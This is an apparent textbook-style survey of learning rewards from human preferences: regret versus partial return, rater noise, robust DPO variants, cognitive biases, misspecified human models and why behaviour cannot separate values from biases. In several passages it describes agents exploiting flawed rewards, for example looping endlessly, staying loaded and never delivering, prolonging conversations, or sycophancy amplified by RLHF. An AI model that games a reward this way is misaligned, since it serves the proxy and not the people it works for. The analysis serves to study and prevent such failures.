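Estimated advantages are riskier because of the missing zero point. For example, suppose a robot loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has −2, because the robot wastes that step and another one to return. If the estimates are 1.5 too high, these scores become 1.5 and −0.5. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action will still reach the goal, but one that maximises the total score will step away and back forever, because each round trip earns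 1. Estimates that are too low can make a robot end a task that it should continue.

Such failures were uncommon in the simulations. In 1,080 runs on small grids, maximising the total and taking the highest-scoring action gave different results 75 times. In 73 of those, whether going round in a loop earned a positive or negative total correctly predicted which approach would do better. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, when there is nothing left to gain or lose, moved the scores closer to the correct zero point, but not all the way.

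Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a more harmful version of the mistake. They assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. If the algorithm assumes they judge only by partial return, and it assigns rewards only to states, it will learn each state's value as that state's reward from one-step comparisons. An agent trained on this reward benefits from staying in a promising position without using it.

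Their example has three states, which could describe a delivery robot. The robot waits ten minutes on average for an order, spends a minute loading for a reward of −1, and gets a reward of 25 during the minute it takes to deliver. At best, it gets a total reward of 24 every 12 minutes, or 2 per minute. Being loaded is worth 20 more than waiting, because a delivery is about to follow. If the algorithm treats this value as a reward, the best policy is to stay loaded and never deliver, which gives a true reward of −1 per minute, the lowest possible.

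The two results are compatible. When both clips start in the same state, the starting value cancels out, so both theories predict the same answers if outcomes are fixed. They differ in what the algorithm learns. An advantage measures how much an action changes the robot's prospects, so standing still in a good position earns nothing extra, whereas a reward equal to the state value gives the robot that value again every minute it stays there. Marklund and colleagues also prove that mixing even a little state value into the reward can cause the same failure, if the final reward is large enough and hard enough to reach again. This is a theoretical result about one small example, and it is unknown how often the failure happens in practice.

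### What the rater expects to happen next

The regret model assumes that people know which decisions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right may approve of a step to the left. An algorithm that models the grid correctly, and assumes that the person does too, will infer that something on the left is valuable. Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting the reward and the person's expectations as two separate unknowns. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers a correct reward even when the expectations are wrong.

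Regret also assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends, which a rater may have good reason to doubt. A road along a cliff is the better route for a perfect driver but not for a clumsy one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such doubts affect people's answers. They showed one group of 46 people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group of 46 a video of it crashing. Both groups then chose between faster and more cautious clips.

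People who had seen the crash favoured caution significantly more (p = 0.015), although the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. Two raters with the same goals may therefore label the same clips differently because they expect different behaviour from the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the current policy's behaviour, and warn that showing only flattering ones would be manipulative.

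### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues kept the algorithm's assumption and tried to make people's answers fit it.

In one experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. In another, they learned to calculate one of the two and practised with feedback. In a variation, participants learned the rule in the van game and then answered questions about a spaceship game with different rewards. The wording experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret).

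The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule:

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
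| New wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, answers matched regret more often than partial return, which supports the 2022 finding. Rewording the question moved people towards partial return by about ten points but had no clear effect on regret. In a fifth experiment, which added tunnels that sent the van to random places, neither of the two new wordings significantly increased agreement with the rule it was meant to encourage. Training in regret did not carry over to the spaceship game, perhaps because it was tiring. Participants found regret harder to work out than partial return.

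The first method requires knowing the true reward, so it is only a proof of concept. The other experiments were small, and their statistical tests treat each person's roughly 50 answers as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. The researchers also excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of the 60 in the wording experiment.

Answers that fitted the assumed model better usually led to better learned rewards, even where the fit had improved only slightly. An exception was training people to use partial return in the van game. They followed the rule, but the learned reward often produced poor driving. The clips were random, and few pairs showed one van finishing before the other, so the answers gave little information about the reward's zero point. Adding 50 simulated answers about such pairs improved the results.

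### Expressing a judgement differently

One objection is that this shapes people to suit the algorithm, when the algorithm is supposed to learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express a judgement, not the judgement itself. For example, someone who agrees to count only what happens inside a clip can think a crash is just as terrible as before.

Teaching people how to answer is different from changing what they prefer, but the distinction is easier to maintain in a game. The researchers had taught everyone the same reward, so they could check what the algorithm learned against it. No such check exists for people's own values, and if people form a preference while answering, a lesson in how to answer may influence that preference.

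Participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those trained in regret averaged 6.3, and those trained in partial return averaged 4.2. Participants trained in partial return were therefore giving some answers they disagreed with. This is acceptable if the algorithm accounts for the future separately and everyone who uses the labels knows the rule. Someone who mistook "better immediate outcomes" for overall approval could wrongly conclude that people approve of a car driving towards a wall.

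### Whole responses from language models

Raters of language models usually compare complete responses to the same prompt, so each response counts as a single step and its partial return is its reward. Standard training maximises that reward for each response separately, ignoring later turns. Knox and colleagues find this hard to justify in a conversation, where a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer.

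The same procedure makes sense if raters judge by regret. Such raters have already taken the later turns into account, so the learned score is an advantage and the model should choose the highest-scoring response. The training code is identical under both interpretations.

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt, which matters when developers add up scores over several turns. A model trained on the total could learn to prolong conversations or cut them short, even if nothing in the raters' comparisons favored doing so.

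This mismatch also matters when people compare unfinished work. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial line of reasoning by where they expect it to lead. If only the final answer earns a reward, every unfinished attempt has a partial return of zero, whether it is promising or hopeless.

Comparing finished attempts at the same task avoids this ambiguity, because partial return and regret then predict the same answers if chance plays no part. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete trajectories for its simulated labels. But a single verdict on a long attempt does not show which steps were good or bad.

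## Random mistakes in the answers

Raters who understand the question and have all the facts still sometimes pick the wrong option because they misread a response or click the wrong button. Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes are most likely when the two options are almost equally good, but a misclick is just as likely when one is obviously better.

### What flipped answers do to the reward

Suppose every answer has the same probability ε of flipping. If people would otherwise choose A over B at a rate q, the recorded rate is

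(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

At ε = 0.2, an algorithm that ignores flips will underestimate every gap:

| True reward gap | True preference | Recorded preference | Gap the algorithm infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 4.4 | 98.8% | 79.3% | 1.34 |
| 6.6 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 1.38 |

If each answer is flipped with probability ε below 0.5, the preferred option in each pair is still more likely to be chosen, so the majority will be right if there are enough answers. For close pairs, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 2.8 at ε = 0.2 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

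Flips shrink large gaps by a larger factor than small ones, so they do more harm than a lower β, which would shrink every gap by the same factor. However much better A is, people never appear to prefer it more than 80% of the time, so the inferred gap never exceeds 1.39. The inferred gaps therefore don't add up. If A is 2.2 above B and B is 2.2 above C, adding the two inferred gaps puts A 2.09 above C, but comparing A and C directly gives 1.34. No reward function fits all three comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model is wrong even though the majority answer is right for every pair.

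Random flips can also put options in the wrong order if nobody compared them directly. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 6.6, 4.4, 2.2 and 0, and people compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With D fixed at 0, the algorithm gives A a reward of 1.38 and B a reward of 2.09. B gets the higher reward because its advantage over D is the sum of two small differences, B over C and C over D, and flips shrink small differences less than large ones.

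### How often raters agree

Measuring ε directly would require knowing the true reward, so researchers usually report how often people agree. In the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time. Participants in Wu's choice-blindness study matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

If two people err independently at the same rate ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². An agreement rate of 63% therefore implies an ε of about 0.25, and 56.1% implies about 0.33. Wu estimates the dataset's noise at only 10–15%, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. The rates calculated from agreement are higher partly because they treat all disagreement as error. Some disagreement comes from close pairs, on which the Bradley-Terry model already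 expects people to split, and from differences in values, which are not mistakes.

Software can also introduce errors. Wu recounts that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. Someone discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

### Simulated teachers for robots

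Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tested how robot learning copes with different kinds of imperfect answers. They started from a simulated teacher who always picks the clip with the higher true reward, then changed one thing at a time:

- One teacher flips 10% of its answers.
- One follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1.
- One skips a pair if neither clip earns much reward.
- One calls two clips equal if their rewards are close.
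- One overweights the end of a clip, with each step counting 10% less than the step after it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the weight.

The two learning algorithms tested in the study often performed poorly with the first two teachers, whose answers could be wrong. On the hard task of making a four-legged robot walk, the teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties led to better results than the one who always chose correctly.

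Lee and colleagues reported these results as charts. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, repeated most of the tests and published figures. The table shows their results for PEBBLE, the stronger of the two algorithms in the 2021 study. The walking tasks are scored by true total reward and the arm tasks by percentage of successes:

| Teacher | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
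|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
| Declares ties | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Overweights the end | 763 | 623 | 99.8 | 48 |
| 10% errors | 749 | 292 | 93 | 37 |
| 20% errors | 490 | 171 | 22 | 20 |
| 30% errors | 230 | 125 | 18 | 16 |

When 10% of the answers were wrong, reward fell by more than half in four-legged walking but only about 15% in two-legged walking. Giving too much weight to the end of each clip reduced reward by 13% in two-legged walking and by little or nothing in the other tasks. These figures are averages of five runs that varied widely, especially for hammering. The rows for wrong answers come from a separate experiment that may have used a different number of answers.

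As in the earlier simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, ties probably help because an "equal" answer is evidence that two rewards are close.

Collecting more answers only partly offset the mistakes. With an error rate of 30%, doubling the number of answers raised the score for two-legged walking from 230 to 431, but raised the success rate for pressing the button only from 18% to 22%.

Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 100 answers each. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward function that experts had written. The robot still learned consecutive backflips with RIME, a method that filters out suspicious answers. In simulated walking tasks, RIME's performance had fallen sharply at a 40% error rate. The tasks differ, but one possible explanation is that the students mostly made errors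 on pairs of similar quality, where errors do less damage than if they were spread evenly over all pairs. The students may also have had a different idea of a good backflip than the experts.

### Flipping labels for language models

Wu ran a similar test on reward models for text, using about 160,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset. After randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels, Wu trained two models on them, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The reward signal, meaning the average learned gap between the preferred and the rejected response, halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

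The flip formula predicts that small gaps will halve at ε = 0.25 and larger gaps at a lower ε. The smaller model's result fits this, but the larger model's gaps shrank less than the formula predicts.

If every gap halves, the ranking stays the same, and developers can compensate for the halved signal with a higher optimisation strength. Accuracy on unseen pairs did hold up well. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

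However, accuracy does not reflect all of the damage. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% flipped, it ranked 20% of them differently. Some of these differences would occur between any two training runs. The correlation between reward and response length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29 with 30% flipped, which suggests that the model relied more on superficial features as the labels became less informative.

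The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu flipped the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, the signal almost vanished in both models, and the smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs. When Wu flipped the clearest 30% instead, the signal stayed largely intact, and the smaller model changed its ranking of 23%. Wu argues that reward models learn most from close pairs, and that these pairs also confuse people most easily.

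This experiment probably exaggerates the danger of ordinary mistakes on close pairs. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model the opposite of what people prefer. Raters who cannot tell two responses apart will instead guess and be right about half the time, which removes information about those pairs.

Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection from up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the selected responses. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. But the reward each model gave its selected response kept rising with N, even for the model trained on 50% flipped labels.

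Neither result at 50% is surprising, because such labels contain no information and the highest of 64 scores will exceed the highest of 8 even if the scores are random. But the experiment is a useful warning that a rising learned reward is not evidence of better responses. The size of the lost benefit is less certain, because the judge was another reward model, and when Wu tested the model trained on the original labels, that model scored its own selections.

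### Misjudging how reliable a person is

A learner can use β to account for mistakes, but it has to choose a value for β. For a reward network trained from scratch on comparisons alone, a wrong value only rescales the reward. The value matters more if the scale of the reward is already fixed, if the learner combines comparisons with demonstrations, or if it uses β to choose its queries.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If a person never errs, the true reward remains a best fit for any assumed β, but if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

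In the earlier example of the cautious and the hurried user, suppose both are equally likely at the start, with a reward gap of 2.2 in opposite directions. If a cautious user gives the wrong answer by mistake, the learner's belief that the user is cautious falls from 50% to 10% at β = 1. At β = 3 it falls to 0.1%, and the learner may stop asking questions. At β = 0.5 it falls only to 25%, but a correct answer would raise it to only 75%, compared with 90% at β = 1, so the learner needs more answers.

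To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues give people a known reward function and ask them to answer according to it. The estimate is the value that makes their answers most probable. For example, if people choose the better option 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, the estimate is β = 1. In simulated grid worlds, 20 such queries were enough for the learner to do about as well as with the true β. Fitting β to demonstrations also helped when the simulated person was short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events.

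Seven people then took part in a study, each giving five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the controls slippery so that demonstrating would be difficult. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations, and helped even more when the learner could choose between the two types of query. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because participants answered them almost perfectly. The study is therefore better evidence for giving each type of feedback its own β than for estimating β when people only answer comparisons.

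A single β also cannot represent random flips. In the example with ε = 0.2, the answers fit β = 0.48 at a gap of 2.2 and β = 0.30 at a gap of 4.4. A β that fits close pairs will make the learner too confident about pairs with a large gap.

### Training methods that allow for errors

Other methods try to correct the flips themselves, and their success depends on what they assume about the errors. The simplest assumption is that every label has the same known flip rate. Robust DPO, or rDPO, then changes the loss to

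[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

If a fraction r of the recorded answers favour A and each answer had probability ε of being flipped, correcting for the flips has the same effect on average as training on answers of which a fraction (r − ε)/(1 − 2ε) favour A. At ε = 0.2, flips reduce a 90% share to 74%, and the correction restores it to 90%. At ε = 0.5, the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information to recover.

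Conservative DPO (cDPO), an older method, is a form of label smoothing. It adds the two losses, with weights 1 − ε and ε, instead of subtracting one from the other. This makes the model less confident, but it applies the flip formula a second time, so 74% becomes 64%. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing with their simulated teachers and found only marginal gains.

Both methods need a value for ε, which is hard to obtain. A recorded preference of 74% could mean a gap of 2.2 with 20% of answers flipped, or a gap of 1.05 with none flipped. Developers can tell these cases apart only by using very clear pairs, where the recorded preference levels off at 1 − ε. They could therefore estimate ε by including some questions with obvious answers.

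Newer methods try to identify which individual labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduces RW-DPO, which gives each label its own flip probability. That probability stays at zero unless the trained model's predictions clearly contradict the label. If the contradiction is strong, the method reduces the label's weight or even reverses it. PLC-DPO, also from 2026, uses the model's predictions to decide how much to trust each label too.

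Luo and colleagues compared these methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with randomly flipped labels. The table shows how often a separate reward model preferred the results to those of ordinary DPO trained without added flips. The researchers gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate:

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
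| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The methods in the last two rows, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, were not very good at finding random errors. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels but performed just as well. Both beat ordinary DPO even without added flips, so much of their advantage may come from a general effect on training, such as preventing overconfidence, or from errors already in the dataset.

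Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. When half of all labels are flipped, even a method that is given the true reward gap d has an error probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(|d|)) in judging whether a single label is flipped. This minimum is 10% for a gap of 2.2 and 45% for a gap of 0.2. Finding flips in close pairs therefore requires several answers per pair, but many preference datasets have only one.

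*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) assumes that errors depend on visible features of a pair, such as the length of the responses. Its method, FA-DPO, estimates this relationship during training. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO ranked 71% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 54% for the best alternative and 48% for rDPO, which assumes a uniform error rate.

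This shows how badly a uniform correction can fail when errors are not uniform. But the comparison favoured FA-DPO because the researchers generated the flips from the same kind of features the method uses. With real labels, it would be hard to tell whether people make more mistakes on long responses or simply like them less.

A more cautious approach assumes only that the recorded preferences are within some distance of the true ones, and trains for the worst case within that distance. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its version of this approach generally did worse than the alternatives when there was little noise and better when there was a lot. Developers who don't know how noisy their labels are could therefore get worse results by using it.

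RIME, a robotics method, relies on an assumption similar to RW-DPO's. It drops answers that are unlikely under the current reward and reverses those with a probability below 0.1%. With 30% simulated errors, it raised the success rate for pressing a button from 22% to 80%, while label smoothing raised it to 28%.

Such filters are risky when the model is wrong and the unusual label is right. Suppose most raters overlook a dangerous dose in a piece of medical advice, and one rater catches it by looking it up. A model trained on all the raters' labels will predict the opposite of that rater's label, and the filter may discard or reverse the only label that reflects the danger. Tests with randomly flipped labels cannot reveal this problem, because in those tests the majority is right.

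## Systematic errors in human judgement

When a person's mistakes are random, most of their answers are still right. A bias, such as caring too little about the future, pushes their answers in the same direction every time, so more answers only make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

In the earlier example, the cautious and the hurried user have rewards for trajectories A and B that differ by 2.2 in opposite directions. Suppose the user is hurried, but footage of near misses alarms them more than they would think reasonable on reflection, so they choose A, the cautious option, 70% of the time. A learner that assumes the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds that the user is cautious by 9 each time the user chooses A and divides them by 9 each time the user chooses B. After seven As and three Bs, the odds are 6,561 to 1 in favour of the wrong type. After 70 As and 30 Bs, they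 are about 10³⁸ to 1. If the same user had no bias but flipped 20% of their answers at random, more answers would lead the learner to the right type.

Adjusting β does not correct for systematic errors, because β describes how much people err, not in which direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long tasks take, and a learner that knows this can infer that the student wanted to finish earlier. A learner that assumes only random error has no more reason to infer this than to infer that the student wanted to finish later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. A learner that attributed the student's late nights of work to a weakness for short-term pleasure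 might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the paper so the student can write it again.

### Biases as changes to one formula

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe many biases as changes to a single rule, the Bellman equation. It defines the value V of a state s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

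For each action, the rule takes the reward r of the next step and adds the value of the state s′ that follows, multiplied by the discount factor γ. It averages this over the states the action might lead to, using their probabilities P, and then picks the best action. Each bias changes one part of the rule:

| Bias | Part changed | How it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | γ | γ is smaller, or the person ignores everything beyond a few steps | With γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps 0.1% of its value, compared with 90% at γ = 0.99 |
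| Loss aversion | r | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), and a loss of x as −c log(1 + x) | With c = 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain |
| Optimism | P | Better outcomes seem likelier, by a factor of exp(ω × value) before rescaling | With ω = 1, a 50% chance of an outcome worth 2 more than the alternative feels like 88% |
| Illusion of control | P | The person raises each probability to the power n and rescales | With n = 2, an 80% chance feels like 94% |
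| Duration neglect | The sum of r and γV | At full strength, only the larger of the present reward and the future value counts | A long pleasant trip is worth no more than its best moment |
| Noise | max | The person picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value) | With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model |

The experiments used demonstrations rather than comparisons. The demonstrators were simulated because researchers cannot recruit a volunteer with exactly one bias or look up a real person's true reward to check what the learner inferred.

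Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave a reward, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the probability of every candidate exactly, so approximation errors could not affect the results. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower was better. If all 64 candidates start out equally likely, a learner that ignores the person scores 4.16. A learner that watches the person and ends up giving the true reward a probability of 0.1% does worse, scoring 6.9.

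A learner can infer the wrong preferences when it treats a person's biases as random noise. Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong human model did far more harm than any of the biases did when the learner modelled them correctly. In one example on a grid, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes they considered both rewards infers that the nearby one is almost as good.

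The model of the human does not have to be perfect to avoid this harm. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed only noise. So did a learner that represented short-sightedness as a low discount factor γ when the simulated person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

### Why a bias can reveal more than perfect rationality

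Chan and colleagues found that, contrary to their expectations, biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones. When the learner knew the person's bias exactly and saw 30 steps of behaviour, this was true of every type of bias except loss aversion, at some strength of the bias.

Planning errors can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner tries to infer how much they care about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars however much they care about speed, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about that preference. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little to them, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if it matters a lot. Leaving the road is worse driving, but it shows the learner that the driver cares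 a lot about speed.

Identifying a driver's reward among four candidates would take 2 bits of information. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead provided less than 0.01 bits, while watching one who planned three steps ahead provided about 1 bit. The learner benefits only if it accounts for the driver's short-sightedness. Otherwise, it might infer that the driver likes leaving the road.

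These results show that a bias can be informative, but they don't show that people's actual biases are. Chan and colleagues compared rationality with each bias at its most informative strength, and some of those strengths are odd. For example, the most informative setting for "illusion of control" was the opposite of that bias, a person who thinks an action's likely and unlikely outcomes are almost equally probable.

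Mistakes in comparisons can show how much better one option is than another. Someone who never errs will choose A over B whether A's reward is 1 higher or 3 higher. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 will choose A 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they err. Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single choice between two actions, which is mathematically the same as a comparison.

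How much the other biases matter depends on what people compare. Someone who judges a clip by where it is heading can be short-sighted or too optimistic about what follows. If both clips show a finished task, optimism has little effect, but duration neglect can still distort how the person adds up what they saw. In the robot simulations by Lee and colleagues, a teacher who gave too much weight to the end of each clip did only modest harm.

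### How accurate the human model has to be

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question, again for learning from demonstrations.

When actions vary continuously, as the angle of a steering wheel does, a tiny error in the assumed human model can cause a large error in the learned reward. One theorem shows that for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible true model, arbitrarily close to the assumed one, for which the squared distance between the learned and true rewards is more than half the largest possible.

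To prove this, Hong and colleagues design the person's behaviour around the data. In their example, people behave as the learner assumes unless their reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny range of actions around the one in the dataset. This range can be so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes, yet the recorded action becomes overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001. The learner misses this evidence. The construction is adversarial, because no ordinary bias would apply only to the actions that someone later happened to record.

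The same trick would not work with comparisons. A comparison has only two possible answers, so making one of them much more likely is itself a large change in behaviour.

The encouraging theorem puts a limit on the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

KL is the divergence introduced earlier, averaged here over the states the person visits. Halving it halves the bound on the squared error, which lowers the bound on the error itself by about 29%.

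The theorem requires both human models to be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, bends downwards everywhere by at least c, and so has at most one peak. Hong and colleagues give the example that if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. Most natural behaviour seems to meet this condition, though they also give a simple navigation task that violates it.

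With unlimited data, the proof has two steps. First, at the true reward, the assumed model fits the data worse than the true model does by exactly the KL term. No reward can make the assumed model fit better than the true model, so the assumed model's fit at the true reward is at most the KL term below its best fit. Second, the fit curve has curvature of at least c, so the fit at a reward a distance d from the best-fitting reward is at least (c/2)d² below the best fit.

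The argument does not rely on demonstrations, so it also holds for comparisons that meet the condition. But c can be very small when preferences are strong. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing A. This is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.01 at p = 99%. Measured by KL, predicting 99% when the truth is 99.9% is no worse than predicting 50% when the truth is 55.8%. But the first error changes the inferred reward gap by 2.3, and the second changes it by 0.23.

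Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's human model from near-perfect play to a model trained on the players' behaviour, the learner's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. This is a mild test, because the learner had to infer only one number and its model improved along a direct path. The theoretical bounds for particular biases can also be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, a true γ of 0.9 and an assumed γ of 0.99, the bound on the KL term is 360, which is too large to be informative.

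*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner with mistaken beliefs about what happened in the trajectories people compared. These beliefs add to the error that comes from having too few answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a set of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. In this example, raters tend to prefer one group of responses, but the fitted reward is higher on average for the other group.

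### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shelf also holds a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but its packaging is so dull that the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The shopper never compared the two packs, so the purchase is not evidence of any of these preferences.

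Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated the best route they knew across a grid with patches of lava, while the robot assumed they were choosing from a different set of routes. They sorted the mismatches into five kinds by how the two sets overlapped and which contained the best route. The median loss of reward was zero for every kind, so most mismatches did not change what the robot did. When both sets contained the best route, assuming too many options slightly increased the average reward, and assuming too few reduced it by the same amount.

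The worst results came when only the robot's set contained the best route and the person also had options missing from the robot's set. The person's choice could then be the worst route in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. The average loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set included all the person's options. One extreme case out of 24 accounts for half of the higher figure. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options.

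Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because the learner knows which two options it showed. But a rater who skips one of two long responses is like the shopper, and an algorithm that assumes the rater read both will make the same mistake as the robot.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner cannot infer both a person's reward and their biases without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes.

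They call whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour a planner. It includes all of the person's skill and all of their biases. The learner sees only the behaviour, which many combinations of reward and planner explain equally well:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
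| The person is perfectly anti-rational | −1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| The person wants nothing | 0 for everything | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward |
| The person's real values and biases, both reversed | The real reward times −1 | Does with any reward what the real planner would do with its opposite |

The same ambiguity exists in the Bradley-Terry model. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, A's reward may be 2.2 higher than B's with β = 1, or 2.2 lower with β = −1, in which case the person usually picks what they like less. Both explanations give the same probabilities for every pair, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Researchers rule out the second by assuming that β is positive.

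When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can compute the behaviour from any reward and planner that explain it, and another short program can turn the behaviour into any of the first three explanations in the table, so none of those three can be much longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of the real reward and planner also takes only a few extra instructions, so simplicity cannot distinguish people's real values from their exact opposite.

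The real explanation is probably longer than the first three explanations, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In a well-known experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the real explanation is longer is a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

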